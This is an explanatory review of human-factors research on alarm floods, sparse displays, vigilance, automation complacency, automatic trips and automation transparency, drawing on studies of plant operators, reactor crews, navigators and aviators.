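The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999 and a fourth edition in December 2024. *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (Plant & Works Engineering, 2024) calls it the leading guide to good practice worldwide. The guide recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. At Milford Haven, the final rate was about 250 in ten minutes. The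 Esso operators had more than twice the recommended number even on an ordinary day.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) uses the same guide and an American standard to define an alarm flood. In its example, a flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when it drops below five. Under HSE's principles, each alarm should be useful and have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out. A message each time the robot arm takes a fresh grip would fail this test because it requires no response. An alarm that sounded half a second before the casting flew off would also fail because the operator would have too little time to respond.

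These limits are sensible, but Emerson, a supplier of control systems, explains that the targets in the main guides and standards rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them. The limits aren't measurements of human capacity. Emerson gives the long-term maximum as twelve alarms an hour, twice the rate of one every ten minutes. A plant that cuts its rate from twelve an hour to six has probably improved, but that doesn't mean its operators will miss half as many faults.

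There is less experimental evidence than one would expect for such an old problem. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) put 92 volunteers in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms and deliberately created alarm floods. The volunteers were split into four groups. Some saw alarms coloured yellow, orange or red by priority, while others saw them all in white. The groups also differed in whether their procedures came on paper, on a screen or from an AI system. The group with coloured alarms and paper procedures rated the support from its procedures slightly higher than the other groups did. Amazu and colleagues left the analysis of actual performance for later.

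Estimates of money saved need even more care. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group concerned with human performance, argues for better alarm handling by citing a trade journal's estimate that a typical plant can save about $3.5 million a year through good control during incidents and transitions. A plant might achieve that saving through better training or better automatic controls, without changing its alarms. Companies that sell alarm software and control room screens also have a financial interest in such estimates. A useful figure would come from comparing how similar operators handle the same faults with the old display and the new one, counting missed faults as well as measuring response speed.

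### Quiet overview displays

Designers have tried to apply the same restraint to the rest of the screen. A quiet overview display uses muted colours while the process is normal and bright colour only for readings outside their normal range. It shows only the few variables that indicate the health of the whole plant. Operators who want more detail can open a second screen for one section of the plant, a third for a piece of equipment, and perhaps a fourth for a single component. In the robot cell, the screen might stay grey through hundreds of swings and then show one orange bar when the grip pressure falls.

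The main danger is that a quiet screen and a broken one can look alike, as working and failed screens did on the Cambrian lines. A small clock that stops when the data stop would let the operator tell them apart with only an occasional check.

*Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design for Control Room Operator Level 1* (Vargas, 2015), a University of Idaho thesis, compared a display of this kind with two busier ones. Three teams from an industry consortium had each designed one of the displays, an overview of a plant that distils crude oil. The 48 participants were working operators at a Sasol site in South Africa, with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each used one design.

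The quiet design, Calm Water, showed the plant as a flat line across the screen. A high reading appeared as a peak and a low one as a valley, with a yellow or red tag to show how serious the deviation was. Normal readings had no tag. The second design, Heat Map, gave every reading a coloured strip that showed its last six minutes. The third, Visual Thesaurus, showed a small gauge for every reading and put a coloured outline round any that had gone out of range.

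Operators watched for readings that changed state and clicked a button for each one before it returned to normal. They also had to look after a second, unrelated process on another computer. Each session lasted about nine minutes, and the experimenters interrupted it to ask questions about the state of the plant.

| Average result | Calm Water | Heat Map | Visual Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations caught | 34.9% | 27.9% | 26.8% |
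| Response time | 27.1 s | 29.3 s | 38.3 s |
| Score on monitoring the second process | 58.3% | 43.7% | 51.8% |
| Questions about the plant answered correctly | 33.4% | 40.0% | 41.8% |

Calm Water users caught significantly more deviations than users of either other display (p = 0.042 for the overall difference). They responded faster than Visual Thesaurus users but not reliably faster than Heat Map users, and on the second process they did better than only the Heat Map group. Calm Water users also had the lowest average score for knowledge of the plant, which counts slightly against the design, although the differences between groups were not significant.

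The share of deviations that operators caught also fits Senders's picture of limited capacity. They caught 37 percent in the easier sessions, which had 24 or 32 deviations, and 23 percent in the harder sessions, which had 47. That is roughly nine to twelve catches in an easy session and about eleven in a hard one. Operators seem to have had time to deal with about ten deviations per session, regardless of how many occurred.

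It is much less clear that quietness explains Calm Water's advantage. Its button labels turned bold when their readings went out of range, so operators could see which button to press, and the other two designs had no such cue. Vargas thinks this cue probably accounts for much of the gain and points out that designers could easily add it to the other displays. He doubts that people watched only the buttons, because their awareness of the plant was not significantly worse. But the study may have been too small to detect such a difference, and awareness was worse on average.

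Heat Map had its own handicap, because its colours darkened gradually and users had to judge for themselves when a reading had passed from one state to the next. All participants also had a conventional diagram of the plant, with its own alarm markers, on the screen above, and could respond from either screen. An eye tracker was meant to show which screen they were using, but its recordings were unusable.

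The pace was also unrealistic. Deviations came at 160 to 313 an hour, while a study that Vargas cites found about three an hour in a normal week at a real plant and 53 during an upset. He expects operators to catch a far larger share at realistic rates. He also did not record false detections, so his results cannot show whether Calm Water users were better at telling real deviations from normal readings or clicked more readily.

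All three teams worked from the same analysis of the plant, and their displays covered broadly the same variables, apart from the history on Heat Map. Calm Water drew on just as many readings but hid the normal ones. At most, the study supports hiding readings while they are normal, not removing them from the system.

### The operator's way of working

A second thesis suggests that the display choices designers argue over may matter less than they think. Bowden (2014), in *Influences of Display Design and Task Management Strategy on Situation Awareness*, had 24 people monitor eight simulated processes at a US Air Force research facility. They tried four layouts, which showed readings as numbers or graphics and arranged them by type or around a drawing of the equipment. While monitoring, they worked through a reading comprehension test, which stood in for the emails and paperwork of a real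 shift.

The layouts made almost no difference. Average situation awareness scores ranged from 75 to 80 percent, a spread that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.445). The one exception was that people predicted which process would go wrong next more accurately with graphics (89 percent) than with numbers (80 percent).

Bowden also noted how each person divided their time. Some finished the reading as fast as they could and then gave the screens their full attention. Others split their attention between the two tasks throughout, and others switched back and forth, focusing fully on one at a time. A few largely ignored the reading. The people who finished the reading first responded to a deviation in 6.8 seconds on average, while those who switched back and forth took 10.3 seconds. The first group also had the highest total scores and reported a much lower workload than the switchers.

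This is roughly what one would expect from the visual load. Finishing the reading permanently removes one source of that load, whereas someone who reads with full attention for long spells cannot see a deviation until they look up. Good task management may therefore help in the same way as a sparse display, by leaving more time to watch the process.

Bowden overstates the effect of people's strategy on performance and workload when he calls it profound. He didn't assign the strategies, so the people who finished early may have been better readers, and the reading test counted towards the total score. The strategies did not differ significantly on the combined score for acknowledging and predicting deviations. The analysis also treated 96 trials by 24 people as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The finding about layouts is also limited, because all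 four showed the same eight processes in different arrangements. A layout with half as much information might have done better or worse.

### Failures nobody foresaw

Designers choose the few variables that a sparse display shows by thinking about what could go wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen's case for ecological displays began with the accidents that designers had not thought of. A sparse display could be at its worst in those accidents, since it would show no sign of a problem while the plant's condition worsened.

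In the leaking water tank, the level does not rise although more water flows in than out. If inflow, outflow and level are each within their normal ranges, a display that highlights only out-of-range readings will not reveal the leak, because the fault shows only when the three are compared. An operator who could see all three readings might notice it, but one looking at a plain grey screen has no reason to check further.

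Defenders of sparse displays can reply that operators can still call up the details. That helps once operators suspect a problem, but in the tank example they have no reason to. A better reply is to change which variables the top screen shows. If it shows the tank's balance instead of its separate readings, it can stay grey while the balance holds and turn orange when the balance fails, whatever the cause. The two camps therefore disagree less on this point than they seem to, because an ecological display can also be sparse.

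Another option is to change what the screen shows as the situation changes. Spielman, Hill and colleagues (2016), in *Full Scale Evaluation of How Task-Based Overview Displays Impact Operator Workload*, tested nuclear control room displays that show one set of information during normal operation and another after an emergency reactor shutdown. The displays deliberately show more at once, but they reduce the effort of looking because they gather readings that operators would otherwise collect by walking up and down a long row of panels. The test involved only seven people with naval nuclear experience and relied on self-ratings of awareness and workload. The approach also requires the designer to decide in advance what information operators will need in each situation.

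Operators who can see the process directly depend less on what the designer chose to put on the screen. If a robot arm fails in a way that no sensor measures, an operator watching through the cell window can still see it. A sparse screen is therefore less risky beside a window than in a remote control room. HSE warns that operators can lose their hands-on overview of the plant when a company moves control to a central room, and removing information from the screen reduces that overview further.

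## The case for changing the job instead of the display

An operator at a window can see a failure that no sensor measures, but only while looking through the window. Advocates of both fuller and sparser displays assume that the operator will be looking at something relevant when the machine fails. Researchers who favor changing the job doubt this, and propose having another machine stop the process, shortening the monitoring periods, or giving the operator other tasks besides monitoring.

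### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of this view. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers can automate only what they can specify, so the operator is left with the rest, usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

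Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites Mackworth's experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults. But alarms fail too, and an operator whose alarm has worked for years will not check it. Some plants made operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

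The argument also assumes that engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. No person can then check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asked how someone could sensibly overrule a computer installed because human judgement was not good enough.

Taking over from the computer is no easier than monitoring it. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct. That skill fades without practice, so years of monitoring can turn an experienced operator back into an inexperienced one. Operators also forget how the plant works and lack an up-to-date understanding of its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over,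 to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a failed computer gets no such preparation, and the plant is probably running abnormally and needs more skill than usual to control.

Bainbridge doubted that better displays would be enough. Operators will not watch a screen that shows the target value beside each reading if the computer almost never fails, and a computer that can calculate the target can also compare it with the reading and sound the alarm. She also wondered whether operators learn less about a plant from a display that they can read without thinking.

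Bainbridge calls the monitoring task "impossible", which goes beyond the vigilance evidence, since Mackworth's watchers got worse at detecting signals but did not stop detecting them. The operator of the robot cell only has to see that a casting is hanging at an angle, not check the arm's calculations, and pressing a stop control takes little skill. Bainbridge's points about lost skill apply much more to pilots, who cannot halt an aircraft in the air and have to fly it themselves.

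### Reliable automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

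For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the changing one. High reliability alone cannot explain this result, because some participants had a constant routine that was consistently poor.

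When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This counts against the view that people cannot watch. The participants watched well enough until they had other work to do, which is closer to what advocates of sparse displays would expect. But the sessions were short, and the routine must have failed far more often than a good industrial system does, or the researchers would have had too few failures to count.

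Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes a passage from 2000 in which Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote that the term "complacency" blames operators for missing signals when the real fault may be poor design. An operator who misses a failure may still have been looking often enough. Suppose a gauge needs a glance every five seconds, as in Senders's model, and a fault shows on it for two seconds before the reading returns to normal. An operator who looks exactly that often will catch about 40 percent of these faults and miss the rest.

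To demonstrate complacency, researchers have to compare how often the operator looked with how often they should have. Kujala and Lappi (2021) make a similar point about drivers. If investigators infer from a crash that the driver was not paying enough attention, they cannot then use inattention to explain the crash unless they have a separate measure of it.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to meet this standard. The model calculates the best way to divide looks among the tasks in a flight simulation with one automated task, and the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have. This is some evidence of complacency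 even by Moray's standard, although the result depends on the penalty the model assigns to each look and each missed failure.

### Why detection declines

The choice of remedy also depends on why people detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) still calls resource theory the dominant explanation. According to this theory, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, so the operator needs rest. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which harder tasks caused steeper declines, especially in people short of sleep. It is not clear what the supply consists of. One proposal involves glucose and the brain's glycogen reserves, but Hemmerich and colleagues think it needs much more evidence.

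Underload theories attribute poor vigilance to boredom instead. In some experiments, people did worse on an undemanding task alone than on two tasks together, and better when the task became more varied. In two newer accounts, the supply of attention also stays constant. In the resource-control account, the mind wanders by default, and people gradually exert less of the control that keeps it on the task. In the opportunity-cost account, people weigh the benefit of watching against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about, though not necessarily consciously. An operator who has seen 20,000 safe swings may expect little benefit from watching the next one.

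Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested depletion against these alternatives in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. In their study, 595 students watched characters flash up about once a second and pressed a key for a zero, but not for a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. The nine-minute task had five blocks, with ten-second breaks between them. About half of the students saw their accuracy score during each break, while the others saw only a message and a countdown.

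Robison and colleagues measured sensitivity with the standard statistic

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Without feedback, d′ fell by 0.17 per block, or about 0.7 between the first block and the last. With feedback, it fell by only 0.03 per block.

The researchers take this as evidence against depletion. A score on a screen might persuade people to try harder, but it could not restore a resource that was running out, and both groups had the same breaks. The argument is good, though not conclusive. Sensitivity in the feedback group rose after the first block, which accounts for part of its flatter slope, and we may not be able to infer much about an eight-hour shift from nine minutes of watching.

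Watchers may also adopt a stricter response criterion as they learn how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports the idea that watchers at first expect too many signals and then adjust. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a new paper by McCarley and colleagues that reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing over a watch, but not in sensitivity. This is hard to reconcile with the falling d′ in Robison's control group, unless part of that fall is the artifact that can appear when false alarms are already rare.

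Lupiáñez and colleagues also describe experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance. They conclude that no single theory explains this decline, and Klein and Feltmate agree. Rest might therefore help one operator, while another might need more interesting work or a better idea of how often castings slip.

The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that laboratories produce the vigilance decrement by forcing people to keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars also detect fewer critical events as time passes, even in realistic conditions. But they also cite a study in which people reading mammograms showed no decline in sensitivity, possibly because missing a cancer matters more to them than missing a zero in a laboratory task.

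### Display features that change the decline

Several features of a display affect the vigilance decrement, so designers can't leave the problem entirely to whoever plans the shifts. Hemmerich and colleagues report larger declines when signals are harder to see, and better performance when people listen for signals than when they look for them.

Event rate, the number of dangerous or harmless events the operator has to judge each minute, also matters. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Raja Parasuraman played people either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could judge from the sound alone. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Sensitivity declined only in people who relied on memory and heard 30 sounds a minute.

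The 1995 meta-analysis found losses of sensitivity in a wider range of tasks, but event rate still mattered. When people compared a physical signal with one they remembered, the average effect size was 0.72 at high event rates and 0.38 at low ones. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites further experiments in which a heavier load on working memory made performance decline faster, although Hemmerich and colleagues mention one that found no such effect.

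The robot arm makes only five swings a minute, which is slow by the standards of these experiments, but the operator has to compare each casting with a remembered picture of a level one. A designer could draw a reference line at the correct angle over a camera image of the gripper, so that the operator could see any tilt directly. This simple change would add an item to the screen, but the operator would no longer have to remember what a level casting looks like.

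A cue, such as a short sound before a risky movement, can briefly make the operator more alert. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish this general readiness from attention to a particular thing, so a useful cue would also have to direct the operator's eyes to the gripper. A cue that sounded only when a casting was slipping would need a sensor to detect the slip, and engineers could connect that sensor to the stop control instead.

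### More automation and its failures

Letting the sensor stop the arm adds automation, and researchers disagree about how this affects the operator. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. On this view, the more of a job automation does, and the more independently it does it, the better people perform while it works and the worse they cope when it fails.

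He and his colleagues tested this with a simulated NASA robot arm that people had to move past hazards to a target, using three camera views. Participants either steered the arm unaided, followed an orange line that showed the right path, or had an autopilot follow the line for them. They had several hours of practice and six trials with perfect automation. In the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. Participants with the autopilot performed best in the routine trials but worst in this final one. The line alone gave some of the routine benefit and reduced performance in the final trial very little.

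Wickens also presents a 2014 meta-analysis that he helped carry out, covering 18 experiments. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then measured, on a scale from −1 to +1, how closely the rankings matched. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51) and with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to be lower (−0.29), though the results varied a good deal between experiments.

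The trade-off was strongest in the six experiments comparing automation that only provides information with automation that also chooses an action. The figures were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. People seem to stay more familiar with the situation when they choose an action themselves than when they approve or watch one. The arm in the robot cell already chooses its own movements, and an added sensor would take over part of the one decision left to the operator.

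Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that any of this applies to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who were not students. Only one of those four tested people after the automation broke down. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and it found no effect of the degree of automation on any of its measures. Jamieson and Skraaning think the meta-analysis may predict how students behave after learning a laboratory task in a few hours, but that designers of power stations should not rely on it.

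Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the prediction on licensed nuclear crews running realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack analogy predicts. They found no effect on workload or on performance when the automation failed.

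Expertise is the most obvious explanation for the difference. A licensed operator knows what the plant should be doing and can use the time automation frees up to watch it, whereas a student may have little idea what to look for. Crew members may also notice what a colleague misses, and in a power station they usually have minutes to respond, while the simulated arm could soon hit the table. But failing to find an effect does not show there is none, especially since experiments with licensed crews tend to be small.

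The trade-off therefore has reasonable support for one person doing a fast and fairly new task, but little for a trained crew doing a slow one. The operator of the robot cell is experienced, but works alone and has only a second or two to act. Wickens, the leading advocate of the lumberjack analogy, thinks a display showing the information behind the automation's decisions can reduce the drop in performance when the automation fails, so he does not see changing the job as the only answer.

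### Automatic trips

An automatic trip halts a process when a measurement crosses a set limit. In the robot cell, engineers could connect a pressure sensor in the gripper to the same circuit as the stop button. Boredom would not affect the trip, and it could act faster than any operator. Bainbridge's advice on when to use a trip depends mainly on how much time there is and how easily the process can stop.

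| Situation | Bainbridge's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Automatic shutdown |
| The process can wait several minutes | The operator works out what is wrong and shuts it down |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | The operator uses responses practised on a simulator, and automation does whatever the operator has no time for |
| The failure takes seconds and gives no warning | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |

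She thinks engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide a reliable response in the last case and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A casting that flies off a second or two after it starts to slip is an example of that case, so by her rule the technician's safety should not depend on the operator pressing a button in time.

The main difficulty is needless stops. If engineers used the sensor from the earlier alarm example as a trip, its 24 false alarms a shift would become 24 halts of the line. Engineers can reduce the number by fitting three sensors and stopping the arm only when at least two detect a slip. If each sensor is wrong 1 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that two or more are wrong on the same swing is

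3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This gives about 0.7 needless stops in a shift of 2,400 swings, and the trip would miss only about three slips in 10,000. But the errors may not be independent. Dirt in the gripper or a faulty power supply could affect all three sensors at once, which would make the real figures much worse.

A trip also responds only to what its designers chose to measure. A pressure sensor in the gripper cannot detect a technician who has climbed over the fence. At Texas City, a trip connected to the faulty level gauge would have let the tower overflow, because the gauge showed the level falling. Stopping is not always safe either. Bainbridge gives the example of an aircraft in flight, which someone or something has to keep stable.

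Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, as the China Airlines autopilot did. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes as well as breached limits, and to fail in a way that people would notice.

A trip doesn't free the operator from monitoring either, because someone still has to catch the failures it misses. Parasuraman's participants had much the same job, and they did it badly when the routine's performance was constant and they had other work. Regular tests are a better safeguard than monitoring. A technician who puts a loose casting in the gripper every Monday can find a dead sensor, so nobody has to notice it during a shift.

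### Shorter watches and active work

Mackworth found that a half-hour break helps, and much shorter interruptions can work too. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a similar clock while also responding to flashes of light. Their performance declined much less when they were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes. But the ten-second breaks in Robison's experiment did not prevent a decline in students who received no feedback.

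Rotating operators every half hour would be practical in the robot cell, where a newcomer can see everything important in a few swings. But Bainbridge also assumes that operators in a large plant need 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process. If so, a half-hour watch there may end just as they have formed a useful picture of it. Rotation also restores detection only to its starting level, so it cannot help with signals that even a fresh operator misses.

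Another approach is to give the operator more to do. The simplest version is the pedal or button that train drivers have to press to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) describes how drivers can learn to operate these devices automatically, even when they are no longer following events properly. The same could happen if the operator of the robot cell had to approve every swing, since pressing a button 2,400 times a shift would soon become a habit.

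Added work could also make monitoring worse. Parasuraman's participants monitored well until they also had to steer and manage fuel. According to underload theories, some extra activity should help, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined under a low or high mental load but not under a moderate one. Another experiment did not replicate this. The safest work to add is probably a task that requires the operator to look at the castings, such as checking each one for surface defects before the arm lifts it.

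Designers could also add artificial signals. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A plant could instead show occasional test images of a tilted casting, tell operators in advance that it does so, and give them their scores, the kind of feedback that helped Robison's students. But more frequent signals make people more likely to respond whether or not a signal is present. In a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate describe, both correct detections and false alarms rose as signals became more common. Test images might therefore reduce missed stops but increase needless ones.

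To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Operators may welcome this. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. If a plant can't allow manual control, she thought its operators must have simulator practice. She also thought the most successful automation might need the largest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice at work, but this is hard to justify to a plant manager who bought the automation to save money.

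### Why the person stays

If people monitor reliable machines so poorly, a designer might prefer to have no operator. Bainbridge gave two reasons why operators usually remain. Automating every mode of operation can cost more than the product is worth, and the public will not accept some dangerous systems without a person in them. The second reason can put someone at the controls whether or not they can do much.

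An operator can also respond to events that nobody designed a trip for. Someone at the window can stop the arm if a technician climbs the fence or the machine makes an unfamiliar noise. After a trip, the operator can look at the gripper and decide whether it is safe to restart. These tasks suit a person better than waiting hours for a one-second slip, but they still require the operator to know what the automation has been doing.

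## Does seeing more of the automation help operators catch its failures?

Operators must still catch the failures that an automatic trip misses, and advocates of automation transparency expect displays that show more about the automation to help. Researchers have tested this by varying how much information people get about the same automation, then comparing their awareness, workload and performance.

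### Seventeen studies

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments of this kind in safety-critical work. Of 1,714 search results, 17 studies met their criteria, the oldest from 2014. About half were military, mostly involving drones or robots that accompany ground troops. In some studies, participants judged the automation's proposals, such as which drone to send on a mission. In others, they supervised the automation and stepped in when necessary, or only watched it.

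| Participants' task | Studies | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with mixed results | No change | Usually more accurate decisions, mixed response times |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower | Mostly better |
| Watching only | 6 | Mostly unchanged | Mixed | Measured in one study, no effect |

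None of the studies found that transparency lowered awareness, and only two found a higher workload. In one, the researchers inferred the increase from how long people's eyes rested on the display. The other used a questionnaire, and the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

Van de Merwe and colleagues reasonably call the effect promising for people who judge proposals or supervise, but few of the participants did such work for a living. Twelve studies used students or members of the public. Of the four that used people with relevant experience, two studied car drivers, one airline pilots and one reactor operators. The studies had between 10 and 176 participants. The displays also varied, and Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistencies even between interfaces from the laboratory that developed the main transparency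 model.

### Three experiments with reactor crews

In the most realistic of the 17 studies, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with crews of licensed reactor operators in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

The first two experiments studied small automatic functions spread around the plant. An interlock, for example, blocks an action that would be unsafe in the current conditions, and a controller keeps a reading such as a water level close to its target. The crews ran the plant themselves and dealt with upsets. On a conventional display, an operator may see that a pump has stopped but not which automatic function stopped it. The transparent displays showed automatic activity beside the component it affected. They also had separate pages that showed a controller or program in detail, and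 gave spoken and written messages about what the automation was doing.

Crews with these displays responded faster to both minor and major upsets. They noticed more deviations in the process and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. They also rated the work as less complex. In the first experiment, where the messages reported only which equipment had failed, the crews' ratings of their own awareness did not change. In the second, some crews also heard why it had failed, and their ratings rose. Explaining a failure may therefore help more than just reporting it, though self-ratings are weak evidence of what people know.

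In the third experiment, an automatic agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. The crews monitored it and took over if it was interrupted. Some crews had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings, while others had two extra displays that listed its current step, its past and planned actions, and any alerts.

The extra displays, which gave crews more information about the agent, made no difference to awareness, workload, the goals the crews achieved or their ratings of their own performance. But crews who had them detected fewer deviations in the reactor process and checked the plant's information less often.

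Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency works for component-level automation, but that developers should be cautious about extending it to agents.

### Why the third experiment turned out differently

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews lacked the capacity to monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention. The equivalent in the robot cell would be a second screen describing the arm's program while the operator was supposed to be watching the castings. If they are right, designers should put information about the automation where the operator already looks. But the first two experiments also included some separate pages, so a separate display cannot be the whole problem.

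Crews without the extra displays may also have had an accidental advantage, because they could follow the agent only by reading the plant's instruments, where deviations would appear. Crews that could read the agent's progress from a list had less reason to check the instruments. The list might also have falsely reassured them, since an agent can work through its steps in the right order while something else in the plant goes wrong.

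Another possibility is that the operator's role matters more than the display. In the first two experiments, the crews were running the plant, and an automatic function interested them because it affected what they were about to do. In the third, the agent had taken over most of their work.

The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the automation, the crew's role and the displays all changed together. A useful test would keep the agent and the task the same and vary only whether the agent's next action appears on a separate screen or beside the pump it is about to start. Until someone runs that test, the result is a reason to doubt separate activity displays, but not to reject every way of showing what an agent is doing.

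It is also unclear how much the drop in checking matters. Operators do not need to search for information they can see at a glance. Shayne Loft and colleagues count a similar drop as a benefit in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), because people decided faster and were no less accurate. But the crews in the reactor experiment checked less and missed more, which suggests that some of the lost checks would have been useful.

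### Ships' navigators and army pilots

Two later experiments also used professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested 34 navigators with a system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and groundings. The display added layers of information about the system's reasoning. The researchers designed it after observing and interviewing 11 navigators about how they avoid collisions, and holding workshops with five.

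*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, reports that the amount of information shown to navigators affected their awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. It concludes that supervisors need insight into the system's reasoning. Because the participants were navigators, this is better evidence than another experiment with students, and it suggests that a well-designed display can add information without making the work feel harder. But their task was to interpret what the system showed them. A navigator who can correctly explain a planned manoeuvre might still be slow to notice, three hours into a watch, that the ship has begun a bad one.

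The second experiment is harder to interpret. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 qualified US Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel tanks. Automation could take over any task when workload rose too high. In half of the ten-minute sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act. In the other half, the aviators saw only the switches for each task.

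Vogl and colleagues report averages that mostly run opposite to their conclusion that the panel increased workload, harmed multitasking and monitoring, and reduced awareness. They recommend hiding the panel by default.

| Average result | Panel shown | Panel hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Score on predicting what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Score on understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
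| Multitasking efficiency | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Score on the warning lights | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.0 | 61.4 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in self-rated workload. With the panel, the aviators predicted, multitasked and responded to the lights better, but understood the situation slightly less well. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number always meant a higher workload, and they may have misread some of the reversed scores. In any case, the experiment does not support hiding the panel. It also offers little support for showing it to someone with a stop control, because it did not measure how often the aviators caught the automation's mistakes.

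### Good advice and bad advice

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have measured this directly in a series of experiments with drones and other unmanned vehicles. In each mission, the participant chooses between two vehicles according to how fast they will arrive, how easily others will spot them and how much fuel they will use. A computer aid, the Recommender, proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant accepts it or picks the other, Plan B. Sometimes the aid proposes the wrong vehicle because it leaves out a relevant factor, such as a thunderstorm on the route, or miscalculates its effect.

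Accepting a wrong proposal is like failing to stop the automation when it should be stopped, and rejecting a correct one is like stopping it needlessly. A display that helped people catch failures would have to reduce how often they accept wrong proposals.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people 120 missions each. For about half the participants, the aid was reliable in 65 percent of missions, and for the rest it was reliable in 90 percent. Some participants saw only the aid's final scores for the two vehicles. Others also saw how it had calculated them, with a symbol for each hazard it had included and the number it had added or subtracted.

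People whose display showed the calculation correctly accepted good advice, and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate, in 94 percent of cases, compared with 88 percent for people who didn't see it. Their correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18, and they reported a slightly lower workload. Seeing the calculation also kept people from dismissing the less reliable aid. When it was hidden, people with that aid used good advice about one standard deviation less well than people with the more reliable aid, but there was no significant gap when it was shown.

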